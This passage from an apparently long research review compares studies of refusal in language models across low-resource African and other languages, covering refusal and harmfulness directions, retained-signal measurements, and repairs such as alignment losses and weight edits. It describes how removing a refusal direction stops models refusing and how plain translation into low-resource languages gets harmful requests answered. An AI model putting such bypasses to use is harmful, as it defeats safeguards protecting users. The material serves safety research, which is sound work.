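retained component = (r_L · r_E) / (r_E · r_E) × 100%

English itself scores 100%. Because each difference stays within one language, anything that sets Swahili text in general apart from English text cancels out.

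Suppose r_E is (10, 0) and r_L is (1, 5). Then r_L · r_E is 10 and r_E · r_E is 100, so the retained component is 10%. The harmful and harmless averages in the second language are about 5 apart, half as far as in English, but they differ mostly in a direction perpendicular to the English difference. A negative retained component means the harmful requests average lower than the harmless ones along the English direction.

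The table gives the retained component at layer 16, in per cent, first for the literal requests and then for the adapted ones:

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 → 2.4 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 8.6 → 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 → −2.9 | −1.6 → −3.7 | 1.0 → −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1 → 1.9 | −7.4 → −7.6 | −1.2 → 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 → −7.7 | 27.3 → 27.7 | −1.1 → −2.3 |

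For the literal requests, 11 of the 12 values are below 10% and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. In Llama, a classifier trained on English activations also identified harmful requests as unsafe with much higher confidence in Swahili than in the other three languages, and native speakers found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili.

The retained component is low mainly because the differences point in other directions than in English, not because they are small. Dividing each retained component by the cosine similarity between that language's difference and the English one gives the difference's length relative to English. By this measure, the literal harmful and harmless averages were 28% to 60% as far apart as in English. If they had differed in the same direction as in English, the retained component would also have been 28% to 60%.

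Cultural adaptation made little difference. It lowered the retained component in Twi and Hausa in all three models, but the largest change anywhere was 3.2 points. Nearly all of the loss relative to English, which is set at 100%, was already present in the literal translations. Local phrasing may still matter for particular requests, but it can't be the main reason for these low averages.

### Do the models encode the harm without acting on it?

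In every model and language, the differences for the literal and adapted requests had a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent a request's meaning in both wordings but don't route it to refusal. Aziz and colleagues similarly conclude that models fail to act on harm they represent, although the measurements seem to conflict.

The high similarity is weak evidence for this because both differences subtract the same harmless average. If the harmful requests differ greatly from the harmless ones for any reason, including topic or style, the two differences will be nearly parallel. For example, if the harmless average is at (0, 0), the literal one at (10, 1) and the adapted one at (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98. It would be just as high if the shared 10 arose only because the harmless examples came from another collection.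 The two versions of a request can also share almost all their words, as in the bank account example, so even a model that understood neither might process them similarly.

The sample answers are mixed evidence too. Oppong and colleagues cite a response in which Mistral promised to help with a Swahili request about selling stolen goods, and they say the model clearly understood the language and the intent. But the reviewers wrote beside the same example that the model failed to understand the literal request and had only a limited understanding of the adapted one. Mistral rambled about Google Translate in response to the literal request, and answered the adapted one by offering a buyer and beginning a list that contained only the word for "goods".

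In other examples, the models plainly hadn't understood. Qwen answered both versions of a Twi request in French and tentatively identified the language as Wolof, which is spoken in Senegal. Mistral produced strings of Amharic letters that weren't words. AfriqueQwen responded to a Twi request about self-harm by copying it and attributing it to a book of the Bible. In some of these languages, particularly Swahili, a model may recognise a harm and still fail to refuse, but that poorly describes a model that can't identify the language of the request.

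### How likely the models were to refuse

Oppong and colleagues considered judge models too unreliable to label answers in these languages. As a supplementary check, they calculated how likely the models were to produce any of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and its Swahili equivalent. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for adapted ones. The researchers conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases.

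That overstates what the check can show, because a model can refuse in many other words. When asked in Swahili about the fraudulent bank account, Llama said it was unable to open accounts, and the reviewers counted this as showing concern for safety. Opening words like these add to the probability only if they are on the list.

The average for literal Swahili requests was 0.22%, whereas in Aziz and colleagues' tests Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama refused 38.6%. The requests were different, and many of LoDNA's are milder, but a gap this large suggests that the list misses most refusals. There is also no figure for English requests to show how likely these phrases are when a model refuses reliably.

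The refusal probabilities don't follow the retained component closely either. Hausa had at most 1.0% of the English signal in any model, yet its refusal probability was 3.57%, at least 15 times that of any other language. Adapting the Hausa requests lowered the retained component in all three models but raised the refusal probability to 3.95%. In Mistral, both measures fell with adaptation, which the researchers cite as a sign that the measures agree. Hausa is a clear counterexample, though the difference could come from which Hausa phrases were on the list.

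### How 9% of the signal can be enough

A small retained component doesn't by itself contradict Aziz and colleagues. They measured the AUC, which can be high even when the groups' average scores differ little, as long as the scores within each group also vary little.

Suppose that harmful English requests score 10 on average and harmless ones score 0. In another language, the averages are 0.9 and 0, so the retained component is 9%. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is

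AUC = Φ(0.9 / (0.5 × √2)) = Φ(1.27) ≈ 0.90

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two scores that both vary. A threshold of 5, halfway between the English averages, would catch almost none of the harmful requests in the other language, since 5 is more than eight standard deviations above their average. A threshold of 0.45 would catch about 82% of them and flag 18% of the harmless ones.

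In this example, a researcher could correctly report that nine tenths of the signal was gone, based on the average difference, or that harm was still easy to detect, based on the AUC.

The example depends heavily on the small spread. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, the AUC would be 0.62. An AUC of 0.85, which most languages in Aziz and colleagues' study exceeded, would require a standard deviation of at most about 0.6, which is 6% of the distance between the English averages. If the retained component were 2%, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.14. Oppong and colleagues don't report the spread along the English direction, so their averages can't be converted into AUCs.

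Adding the English signal can make a model refuse even a request that carries almost none of it. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, restored refusals in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Igala by adding the English refusal direction to models' activations. The models included Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in which Hausa requests had retained about 1% or less of the signal. As with Aziz and colleagues' additions, the restored refusals don't show that the requests themselves had produced any of the signal.

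### Where the studies still conflict

This reconciliation works only if the retained component is positive. If it is negative, harmless requests score higher on average than harmful ones. With bell curves of equal spread, the AUC must then be below 0.5, and a smaller spread would lower it further. A new threshold can't correct this, because the scores are in the wrong order.

The two studies overlap in four combinations of model and language. The first column of figures is LoDNA's retained component for literal requests, and the others are refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues, all in per cent:

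| Model and language | Retained component | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen, Swahili | −1.1 | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen, Amharic | −1.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Aziz and colleagues report that the AUC was far above 0.5 in every low-resource language and model. For Swahili in Llama, this is easy to reconcile with LoDNA. On the scale of the example, the averages would be 2.7 apart, and the AUC would be at least 0.85 if the standard deviation were no more than about 1.9. Llama was also the most selective model here, refusing many harmful requests and almost no harmless ones.

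The other three combinations conflict. The two values for Qwen are close enough to zero that their signs may be due to chance, but even a value of exactly zero would imply an AUC of about 0.5. The refusal rates don't resolve the conflict. In Amharic, both models refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, as expected if they had little usable signal. In Swahili, Qwen refused harmful requests 14 points more often than harmless ones, so its activations must distinguish the two, though not necessarily along the English direction.

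### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in at least four ways that affect these combinations:

| | Oppong and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction computed from | English | Ten high-resource languages together |
| Layer | 16 in both models | 15 in Qwen, 10 in Llama |
| Harmful requests | Do-Not-Answer, corrected by native speakers | AdvBench and two similar sets, machine-translated |
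| Harmless requests | Different collections in English and the African languages | The same Alpaca instructions in every language |

A direction computed from ten languages may capture more of what they share and less of what is specific to English. Aziz and colleagues found that removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one in Qwen, but about equally in Llama. English alone can be enough, since Balani and Panda's English-trained classifier also worked on everyday requests in Swahili and Amharic.

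Unlike a difference between averages, their classifier can give less weight to parts of the activation that vary widely within each group, so it might work where a plain difference fails. LoDNA reports a similar case in Mistral, where an English classifier rated harmful Swahili requests as unsafe with fairly high confidence, although the retained component was −7.4%. The published confidences cover only harmful requests, so the classifier might have rated harmless ones as unsafe with the same confidence.

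The choice of layer is a plausible explanation for Llama but not for Qwen, where the two studies measured at neighbouring layers. Aziz and colleagues chose each model's layer by its effect on refusals, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in every model because it falls in the middle to later part. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) shows that measuring at a single layer can mislead. The refusal directions in Bashkir and Tajik aligned with the English one, but at layers other than the one where the researchers had extracted the English direction. Adding or removing the English direction still affected refusals in both languages, so it can have an effect even when alignment at one layer is poor.

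Layers may also differ in the kind of harm they represent. Balani and Panda's English classifier worked best at layer 13 of Qwen when the harmless requests were unrelated to the harmful ones, and at layer 23 when the two were similarly worded. They suggest that separating similarly worded requests takes more computation because it depends on meaning. Layer 16 lies between those layers.

The way a model splits text into tokens is a less likely explanation. Oppong and colleagues suspect that splitting Amharic into many small pieces distorts their measurements. This could weaken the signal, but Aziz and colleagues used the same models, which split Amharic in the same way. Balani and Panda also found that Qwen needs about as many tokens for Hindi as for Amharic, just over five per English word. Yet with similarly worded harmless requests, the AUC stayed far higher in Hindi than in Amharic.

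Differences between the harmful requests could explain part of the conflict. Do-Not-Answer includes milder questions than Aziz and colleagues' sets, such as a request to prescribe antidepressants. If models mainly detect alarming words in Swahili and Amharic, they would have less to detect in LoDNA's requests. That could explain a value near zero, but less easily a clearly negative one.

The negative values probably come from the harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues used the same contrast in every language, but Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from different collections. They used one for English, another for Amharic, Hausa and Swahili (Aya, a multilingual set of prompts and answers), and a collection of translated sentences for Twi. Each difference therefore reflects both harm and any other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which can vary by language.

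This can reverse the result even if the model represents harm equally well in both languages. Suppose that activations have one axis for harm and one for style. In English, the harmful average is 3 higher than the harmless one on the harm axis and 4 higher on the style axis, so r_E is (3, 4). In Swahili, the difference on the harm axis is also 3, but the harmless prompts come from another collection and the difference in style is −3, so r_L is (3, −3). The retained component is then

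(3 × 3 + 4 × (−3)) / (3² + 4²) = −3 / 25 = −12%

The harm signal is exactly as strong as in English, but the retained component is lower than any value in LoDNA. A mismatch in style could also raise the retained component, so even the 27.3% for Swahili in Llama may not measure harm alone.

Nobody has measured the size of this effect, which could be done by translating the harmless English prompts into the four languages and recomputing the differences. If Qwen's value for Swahili then rose well above zero, the conflict with Aziz and colleagues would largely disappear. If it stayed at or below zero, the cause would have to be the harmful requests or the use of English alone, since the layers in Qwen are almost the same.

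## Two signals: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Aziz and colleagues measured each request at a single token, as did Oppong and colleagues. When a model doesn't refuse, one measurement can't show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and didn't act on it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that a model has separate signals for recognising harm and deciding to refuse, which researchers can read at two different tokens.

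Earlier work focused on one signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped it from refusing, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless requests. Many researchers assumed that this direction also represented harm.

### Two tokens

Before a chat model processes a request, software adds a few fixed markers after it to show that the user has finished and the answer comes next. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker. Both activations can hold information about the whole request, because no part of it comes after either position.

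Without the markers, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%, and the refusal rates for Llama 2 and Qwen2 fell from 98% or more to between 81% and 85%. The models seem to form part of the decision to refuse while they process the markers.

The researchers tested what each position represents by using requests that the model had misjudged, either answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one, such as a question about "strangling" stock options. They first averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model had refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it had answered. They then checked which average the activations of the misjudged requests resembled more.

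At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the last marker, requests grouped by whether the model had refused them. All three models showed this shift.

The pattern is weaker for individual requests. When Zhao and colleagues used the first signal as a classifier, it detected 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The classifier missed over 40% of these requests for each of the two newer models, either because the models did not recognise the harm or because the classifier failed to detect it.

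The classifier certainly caused some of the errors. On a separate set of harmful texts, the Qwen2 version detected 21.5% of the sexual content, which rose to 94.1% after the researchers added examples of sexual content. The harm signal differs between kinds of harm, so a direction computed from some kinds can miss others.

### Changing one signal at a time

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added, and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

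Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers designed a task in which recognising harm should lead to a positive answer. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them unchanged. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

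The harmfulness direction leads to refusals in ordinary use but to "Certainly" here, so it does more than make negative words more likely, which may be almost all that the refusal direction does.

The comparison was not quite even, though, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to every token, including the markers. When they restricted the refusal direction to the request itself, it had almost no effect. The opposite answers therefore depend partly on where the researchers added each direction. The restricted test still supports the narrower claim that the refusal direction doesn't change how the model judges the request.

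How one signal leads to the other seems to vary between models. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even a very large increase in harm recognition didn't increase refusals. In Sarvam-30B, the model built for Indian languages, Kompella and Mahajan found that adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals, while adding the refusal direction did so in at most one of five trials. This is nearly the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.

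If the two signals can be measured reliably, their combination indicates where a failure occurs:

| Harm signal | Refusal signal | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | The model didn't understand the request or didn't recognise the harm |
| Strong | Weak | The model recognised the harm, but this didn't lead to a decision to refuse |
| Strong | Strong | If the model still helps, the failure comes later, while it writes the answer |
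| Weak | Strong | The model refuses for another reason, as in a reflexive refusal |

### Plain translations in 18 languages

*Minionese* applied this approach to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. It paired each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless version, made by replacing the harmful phrase while keeping the length and sentence structure. Google Translate then put both versions into 17 other languages.

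In plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful requests in the best-resourced languages and nearly 80% in the lowest-resourced ones. Its failure rate was 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu. In the lowest-resourced languages, Qwen failed to refuse about 55% on average and Aya about 35%. Swahili was an exception within its group, as Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili requests and Aya 95%. Hindi is in the same group, but Llama failed to refuse only 15% of the Hindi requests.

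These rates measure how often the models failed to refuse, because any answer that the judge model didn't label a refusal counted as a successful attack. The researchers excluded answers that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but a fluent answer to a different question would still count. The published rates also cover only harmful requests, so Aya's better result in low-resource languages could reflect general caution. An earlier Aya model often refused harmless Somali prompts in Dahir's control.

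The measurements inside the models follow the four resource levels:

| Level | Languages | Separation of harmful and harmless requests | Classifier AUC | Angle to the English harm directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | High | At least 0.85 | 40–65° |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | High | At least 0.85 | Larger |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | Lower, especially in Swahili | At least 0.85 | Larger still |
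| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | Lowest, around zero in Guaraní | Near 0.5 in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu | 85–90° |

The separation is a silhouette score. To compute the AUC, the researchers trained a new classifier in each language, so each classifier can detect harm even if the model represents it differently than in English. An angle of 0° would mean that the harm directions in a language match the English ones, and 90° would mean they are unrelated.

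The researchers also measured how much higher harmful requests scored than harmless ones along the English refusal direction, after adjusting it to work across languages. In Qwen, the difference was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. In Aya it fell from 6.1 to 3.8, and in Llama from 2.8 to 0.75. It was close to zero in Swahili and in all languages at the lowest level.

### Which signal is missing?

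*Minionese* sorts the failures into three types. A failure is "upstream" if the harm signal is too weak, "downstream" if the model represents the harm but the refusal signal is suppressed, and "mixed" if both signals are weak. In all three models, most failures were mixed. A few in the lowest-resourced languages were upstream, and none were downstream.

They applied these labels to each layer in each language, not to individual requests. For example, the results don't show what share of the unrefused Yoruba requests the model failed to recognise as harmful.

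The "mixed" label is also ambiguous. The researchers define it as weakness in both signals, which would mean that the failure lies at least partly in recognition. But when they discuss the results, they describe a usable harm signal that fails to trigger refusal, so the failure comes after recognition. The paper's main conclusion, that the refusal mechanism remains intact but isn't triggered, relies on this second description.

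Swahili is the study's best example of information about harm not leading to refusal. A classifier could separate harmful from harmless Swahili requests well, yet Qwen and Aya refused almost none of the harmful ones, and the two kinds of request scored about the same along the shared refusal direction.

In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than guessing in the late layers. The models may never have represented the harm, or they may have represented it only in earlier layers. Aziz and colleagues could detect harm in Yoruba in the middle layers of two of the same models, but their task was easier because they compared harmful requests with unrelated everyday ones.

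The matched pairs in *Minionese* are a harder test, but they don't rule out a reaction to single words. In one pair, the harmful version mentions violence, while the harmless version asks for a letter encouraging "peace and support". A classifier could separate these two just by detecting the violent words, but that wouldn't be enough on Balani and Panda's hard set.

A classifier can also detect harm in a model's activations before the model has learned to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found this in base models, which have had only pretraining. The chat versions differed mainly in how strongly their layers turned harmful requests into a signal to refuse. The high AUC in Swahili could therefore reflect what the models learned in pretraining, even if their refusal training did not extend to Swahili.

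### Where the signals part in the layers

*Minionese* finds that the differences between resource levels appear by the middle layers and that later layers don't reduce them. This suggests that low-resource languages are at a disadvantage before the model finishes deciding.

According to *HARC* (2026), the harm and refusal directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Kompella and Mahajan found that the difference between refused and answered requests along the harmfulness direction peaked around the middle of Sarvam-30B's 19 layers. The change that accompanied refusal kept growing until the last layer and was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction throughout.

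A weak harm signal in the middle layers suggests that the model has trouble recognising harm. If that signal is as strong as in English but the refusal signal in the late layers is weak, the problem is more likely in the step from recognising harm to deciding to refuse.

### Weak signals and noisy ones

The relation between the two signals in *Minionese* is hard to explain. If recognising harm leads to refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. In Qwen they did, with a correlation of 0.53. In Aya and Llama the correlations were −0.79 and −0.68, so languages with stronger harm signals tended to have weaker refusal signals. With 18 languages, these negative correlations are unlikely to be due to chance.

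The researchers take this as evidence that the two signals are separate. But some of the harm signals may be large because they are noisy. In at least some of the models, Yoruba and Zulu had unusually large harm signals compared with their refusal signals, even though the classifiers could barely detect harm in these languages in the late layers.

Measuring the length of a difference between two averages can produce such a result. Suppose that an activation has 4,000 numbers, that each varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that harm has no effect on any of them. With 385 harmful and 385 harmless requests, the two averages will still differ slightly by chance in every number. The expected length of the difference is about

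√(4,000 × 2/385) ≈ 4.6

If the activations in another language vary twice as much, the length will be about 9.1. That language then appears to have a stronger harm signal, even though neither language has one.

One way to check whether the difference is only noise is to compute the direction from half of the requests and score the other half along it. If it is noise, the harmful and harmless requests in the second half will have about the same average score. If the signal is weak but real, the harmful ones will score slightly higher on average, and repeating the test with different halves will give similar results.

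Kompella and Mahajan also recomputed Sarvam-30B's harmfulness direction 500 times from random resamples of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the English direction and those for five Indian languages stayed at 0.90, give or take 0.01. The harm signal was weaker in the other languages, at 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English, but its direction was consistent.

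Adding the harmfulness direction made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The same direction made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. The difference from the random direction shows that the harmfulness signal, though weak, isn't noise.

A cosine similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 26°. In *Minionese*, even the best-resourced languages were 40 to 65° from English. It would be surprising if German were much further from English than Tamil is. The two studies used different models, but they also measured the angles differently. Kompella and Mahajan compared averages, while *Minionese* compared the weights of classifiers. Those weights can vary considerably when each activation has thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred examples. This variation may also explain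 some of the larger angles in low-resource languages.

### Do two positions isolate two concepts?

Zhao and colleagues tested the tokens around their two positions. Only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mismatched request by harm in all three models, which is good evidence for using that position in English. They present their results as proof that the signals can be separated, but don't claim to fully explain where models store them.

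The best token position to measure may differ in other languages. An English request often ends with the thing the user wants, while a Hindi or Japanese one usually ends with a verb. A model might therefore recognise the harm at a different point in each language, and a measurement at the last token could find a weaker signal even if recognition was just as good. Comparing positions again in each language would show whether this happens.

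*Minionese* doesn't fully separate the positions either. It uses both to compare the harm and refusal signals, but describes the other measurements, including the AUC, as coming from the last marker. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations there mainly reflect the decision to refuse. In English, a classifier at that position could therefore detect harm indirectly, from the model's decision. This can't explain the high AUC in Swahili, where Qwen and Aya almost never refused.

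The decision may also be incomplete at the last marker. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction to Sarvam in a single step, the effect faded within a few layers and didn't reach the output. The direction produced refusals only when they added it at each step of generating the answer. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the three models in *Minionese* don't, so this result may not apply to them.

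### More than one way to refuse

*Minionese* computed its refusal direction from English and used it for every language. This choice had some support, since Wang and colleagues, who built PolyRefuse, found that removing the English direction also prevented refusals in other languages. But *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* points out that only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, was truly low-resource.

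Even in English, a single direction doesn't cover every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost unrelated.

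Adding any of the 11 nevertheless had much the same effect. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, both for requests the model should refuse and for requests it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording, which ranged from warnings about harm to short statements that the model didn't understand.

Removing directions revealed more of a difference. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests, across all kinds, that the models no longer refused:

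| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Lowest to highest of the 11 | 0.9–73.5 | 14.1–39.1 | 0.0–14.1 |
| One direction computed from all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core shared by the kinds of refusal. They conclude that refusals combine this core with additional features for particular reasons and styles. They also say that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the small changes in the first row.

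*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that wrongly refusing a harmless request involves a different direction from refusing a harmful one. Both studies examined refusal, and Joad and colleagues took most of their measurements just before the answer, so neither shows whether recognition of harm has a similar structure.

In the web-page study, small models often declined requests in low-resource languages because they couldn't read them. If these answers resemble the refusals of incomplete or impossible tasks that Joad and colleagues studied, they may score low along a direction computed from English safety refusals. A judge could then count an answer as a refusal even though the measurement inside the model shows almost no refusal signal.

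One remedy is to compute a refusal direction in each language from harmful requests that the model refused and ones that it answered. This requires enough of both, but *Minionese* reports that Llama refused none of the plainly translated requests in Yoruba.

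## What successful repairs show about the cause

Successful repairs also give evidence about why a model didn't refuse. If researchers change a model so that it refuses harmful requests in Swahili, but it understands Swahili no better than before, then it must already have understood enough to refuse and lacked only the link from understanding to refusal. If refusals improve only after the model trains on more Swahili text, and comprehension improves too, then poor comprehension was probably the problem.

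This reasoning requires three measurements before and after the repair: how often the model understands harmful requests, how often it refuses them, and how often it refuses harmless ones. Without the third measurement, a model that refuses every request in Swahili would look repaired. Most tests of repairs report only how often the answers are safe or unsafe.

### Pulling translations together

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary English safety training, which teaches a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They add translations of each request into nine other languages, without answers, and also train the model so that its activations for a request point in the same direction in all ten languages.

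To measure this, they take the activation at the last token of each version, pass it through a small trainable layer and scale the result to a length of 1. They then stack the ten results in a matrix. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, which measure how far the ten vectors spread along different perpendicular directions. The added loss, which training tries to reduce, is

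L = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

τ controls how strongly the loss favours the largest singular value, σ₁. For two languages whose activations have a cosine similarity of c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). Unrelated activations (c = 0) give 1 and 1, and activations in the same direction (c = 1) give 1.41 and 0. The loss falls as σ₁ grows relative to the other values, so training makes the activations for translations more similar.

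The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 2,835 training requests and 180 test requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 for safety. The table shows the share of safe answers in English and four of the five low-resource languages, in per cent:

| Model and training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish |
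|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 93.3 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 21.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen, English only | 99.4 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 30.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, with added loss | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemma, before | 95.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 41.1 | 18.9 |
| Gemma, English only | 95.0 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemma, with added loss | 98.3 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

English training alone barely helped in Swahili or Kurdish, while the added loss brought results in every language close to those in English. The safe answers used in training were all in English. The translations tripled the training text, but only to about 1.8 million tokens, far too little to teach a model a language. At first sight, these results suggest that the models already understood the requests and needed only a connection to the refusals they had learned in English.

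The results of training Qwen models of different sizes in English also fit this. The training raised the share of safe Kurdish answers by 23 percentage points in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 in the one with 3 billion and 5 in the one with 7 billion. A larger model usually knows a language at least as well, so if poor comprehension were blocking the transfer, the gain should have grown with size. Lingua-SafetyBench found similarly uneven gains, with larger Qwen models improving most in English and Chinese.

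However, the researchers didn't test comprehension before or after the training, which could have improved the model's understanding of harmful requests in particular. Each Kurdish request came with an English version, and the model had to treat the two alike. From these 2,835 pairs, a model could learn the Kurdish words it needs to recognise similar requests.

The phrasebook explanation can't account for the results in languages that weren't in the training. On MultiJail, Qwen's average rate of unsafe responses in Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English training and to 0.5% with the added loss. Either Qwen already understood these requests and now acts on that understanding, or it has become generally more cautious.

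The study does not report how often the model refuses harmless requests, which would help to decide between the two. The loss does not require a model to distinguish between different requests, so a model could satisfy it by treating all requests in all languages alike. Every training request also came with an unsafe answer to avoid, so the data did little to encourage helpfulness.

After training, the models could still answer multiple-choice questions. Qwen's score on an English knowledge test hardly changed (76.4 to 76.3), but its average in five of the other training languages fell from 51.2 to 48.5. Gemma's average in those languages rose from 51.4 to 53.5. These scores are only a partial check on general ability, because the multilingual test leaves out Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, and Kurdish is where Gemma's share of safe answers rose most.

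### What changed in Swahili?

Bu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge on both PKU-SafeRLHF and MultiJail, but with different instructions. On MultiJail it could label an answer invalid, as in the 2023 tests. On PKU-SafeRLHF it gave only a score, with higher scores for answers that follow the user's instructions and are harmless. For Qwen, the two tests give very different pictures of Swahili, in per cent:

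| Training | English: not safe, PKU-SafeRLHF | English: unsafe, MultiJail | Swahili: not safe, PKU-SafeRLHF | Swahili: unsafe, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.7 | 7.3 | 93.9 | 30.8 |
| MPO | 18.9 | 6.4 | 95.6 | 0.3 |
| With added loss | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.6 |

*MPO* (2025) uses a rival method, training the model to have the same gap between the rewards for safe and unsafe answers in other languages as in a dominant language such as English. After this training, Qwen gave almost no unsafe answers in Swahili by one test, but almost no safe ones by the other.

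The difference in requests between the tests can hardly explain a gap of 95 points when the gap in English was 13. More likely, most of the Swahili answers were unusable, so the judge marked them invalid on MultiJail and scored them poorly on PKU-SafeRLHF. If so, MPO produced safety-by-failure in Swahili, which looked like an excellent repair when measured by MultiJail's unsafe rate.

Many of Qwen's Swahili answers may have been unusable before any repair, too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the same model solved 90% of school maths problems in English and 14% in Swahili. The Swahili score is consistent with poor Swahili ability, but the test is only a rough guide to language ability, since Qwen solved only 27.2% of the problems in French.

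The added loss may therefore have mostly replaced confused answers with refusals, and those refusals may have been in English. Bu and colleagues applied the loss at the model's last layer, close to where it produces the first word of its answer. Drawing the Swahili activation towards the English one there could make the model begin with an English apology, as it would for an English request. Neither set of judging instructions mentions the language of the answer, so an English refusal would count as safe.

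Another of their experiments supports this route. They applied the loss at different layers, and the share of safe answers was highest when they used the last layers. Multilingual knowledge scores improved when they used the middle-to-late layers but dropped when they used the last. If better comprehension had caused most of the new refusals, one would expect safety and knowledge scores to improve at the same layers. The large safety gain from the last layers suggests that the training mainly changed how the model starts its answers.

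### Editing the weights of a few neurons

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate a change to the model's weights directly instead of training the model. They look for "safety neurons", single numbers inside a layer that differ strongly and consistently between harmful and harmless requests. They adjust only the weights that feed these neurons, so that a harmful request in a low-resource language activates them as its English version does.

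Let X_low hold the layer's inputs for harmful requests in low-resource languages, and X_safe its inputs for harmless ones. D is the gap between the neurons' English values and their current values. The edit ΔW is the change in weights that minimises

‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term closes the gap for harmful requests. The second penalises any effect on harmless ones, and the third keeps the edit small. The settings γ and λ weight the penalties. The researchers also limit the edit to a few independent directions, and a formula then gives the best solution in one step.

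Suppose a safety neuron receives the inputs (1, 1) from a harmful Bengali request and (0, 1) from a harmless one. With weights (1, 0), its values are 1 and 0. If the harmful request produces a value of 4 in English, adding (3, 0) to the weights raises the Bengali value to 4 and leaves the harmless one at 0. But if both Bengali requests produced the inputs (1, 1), any change to the weights that raised one value would raise the other equally.

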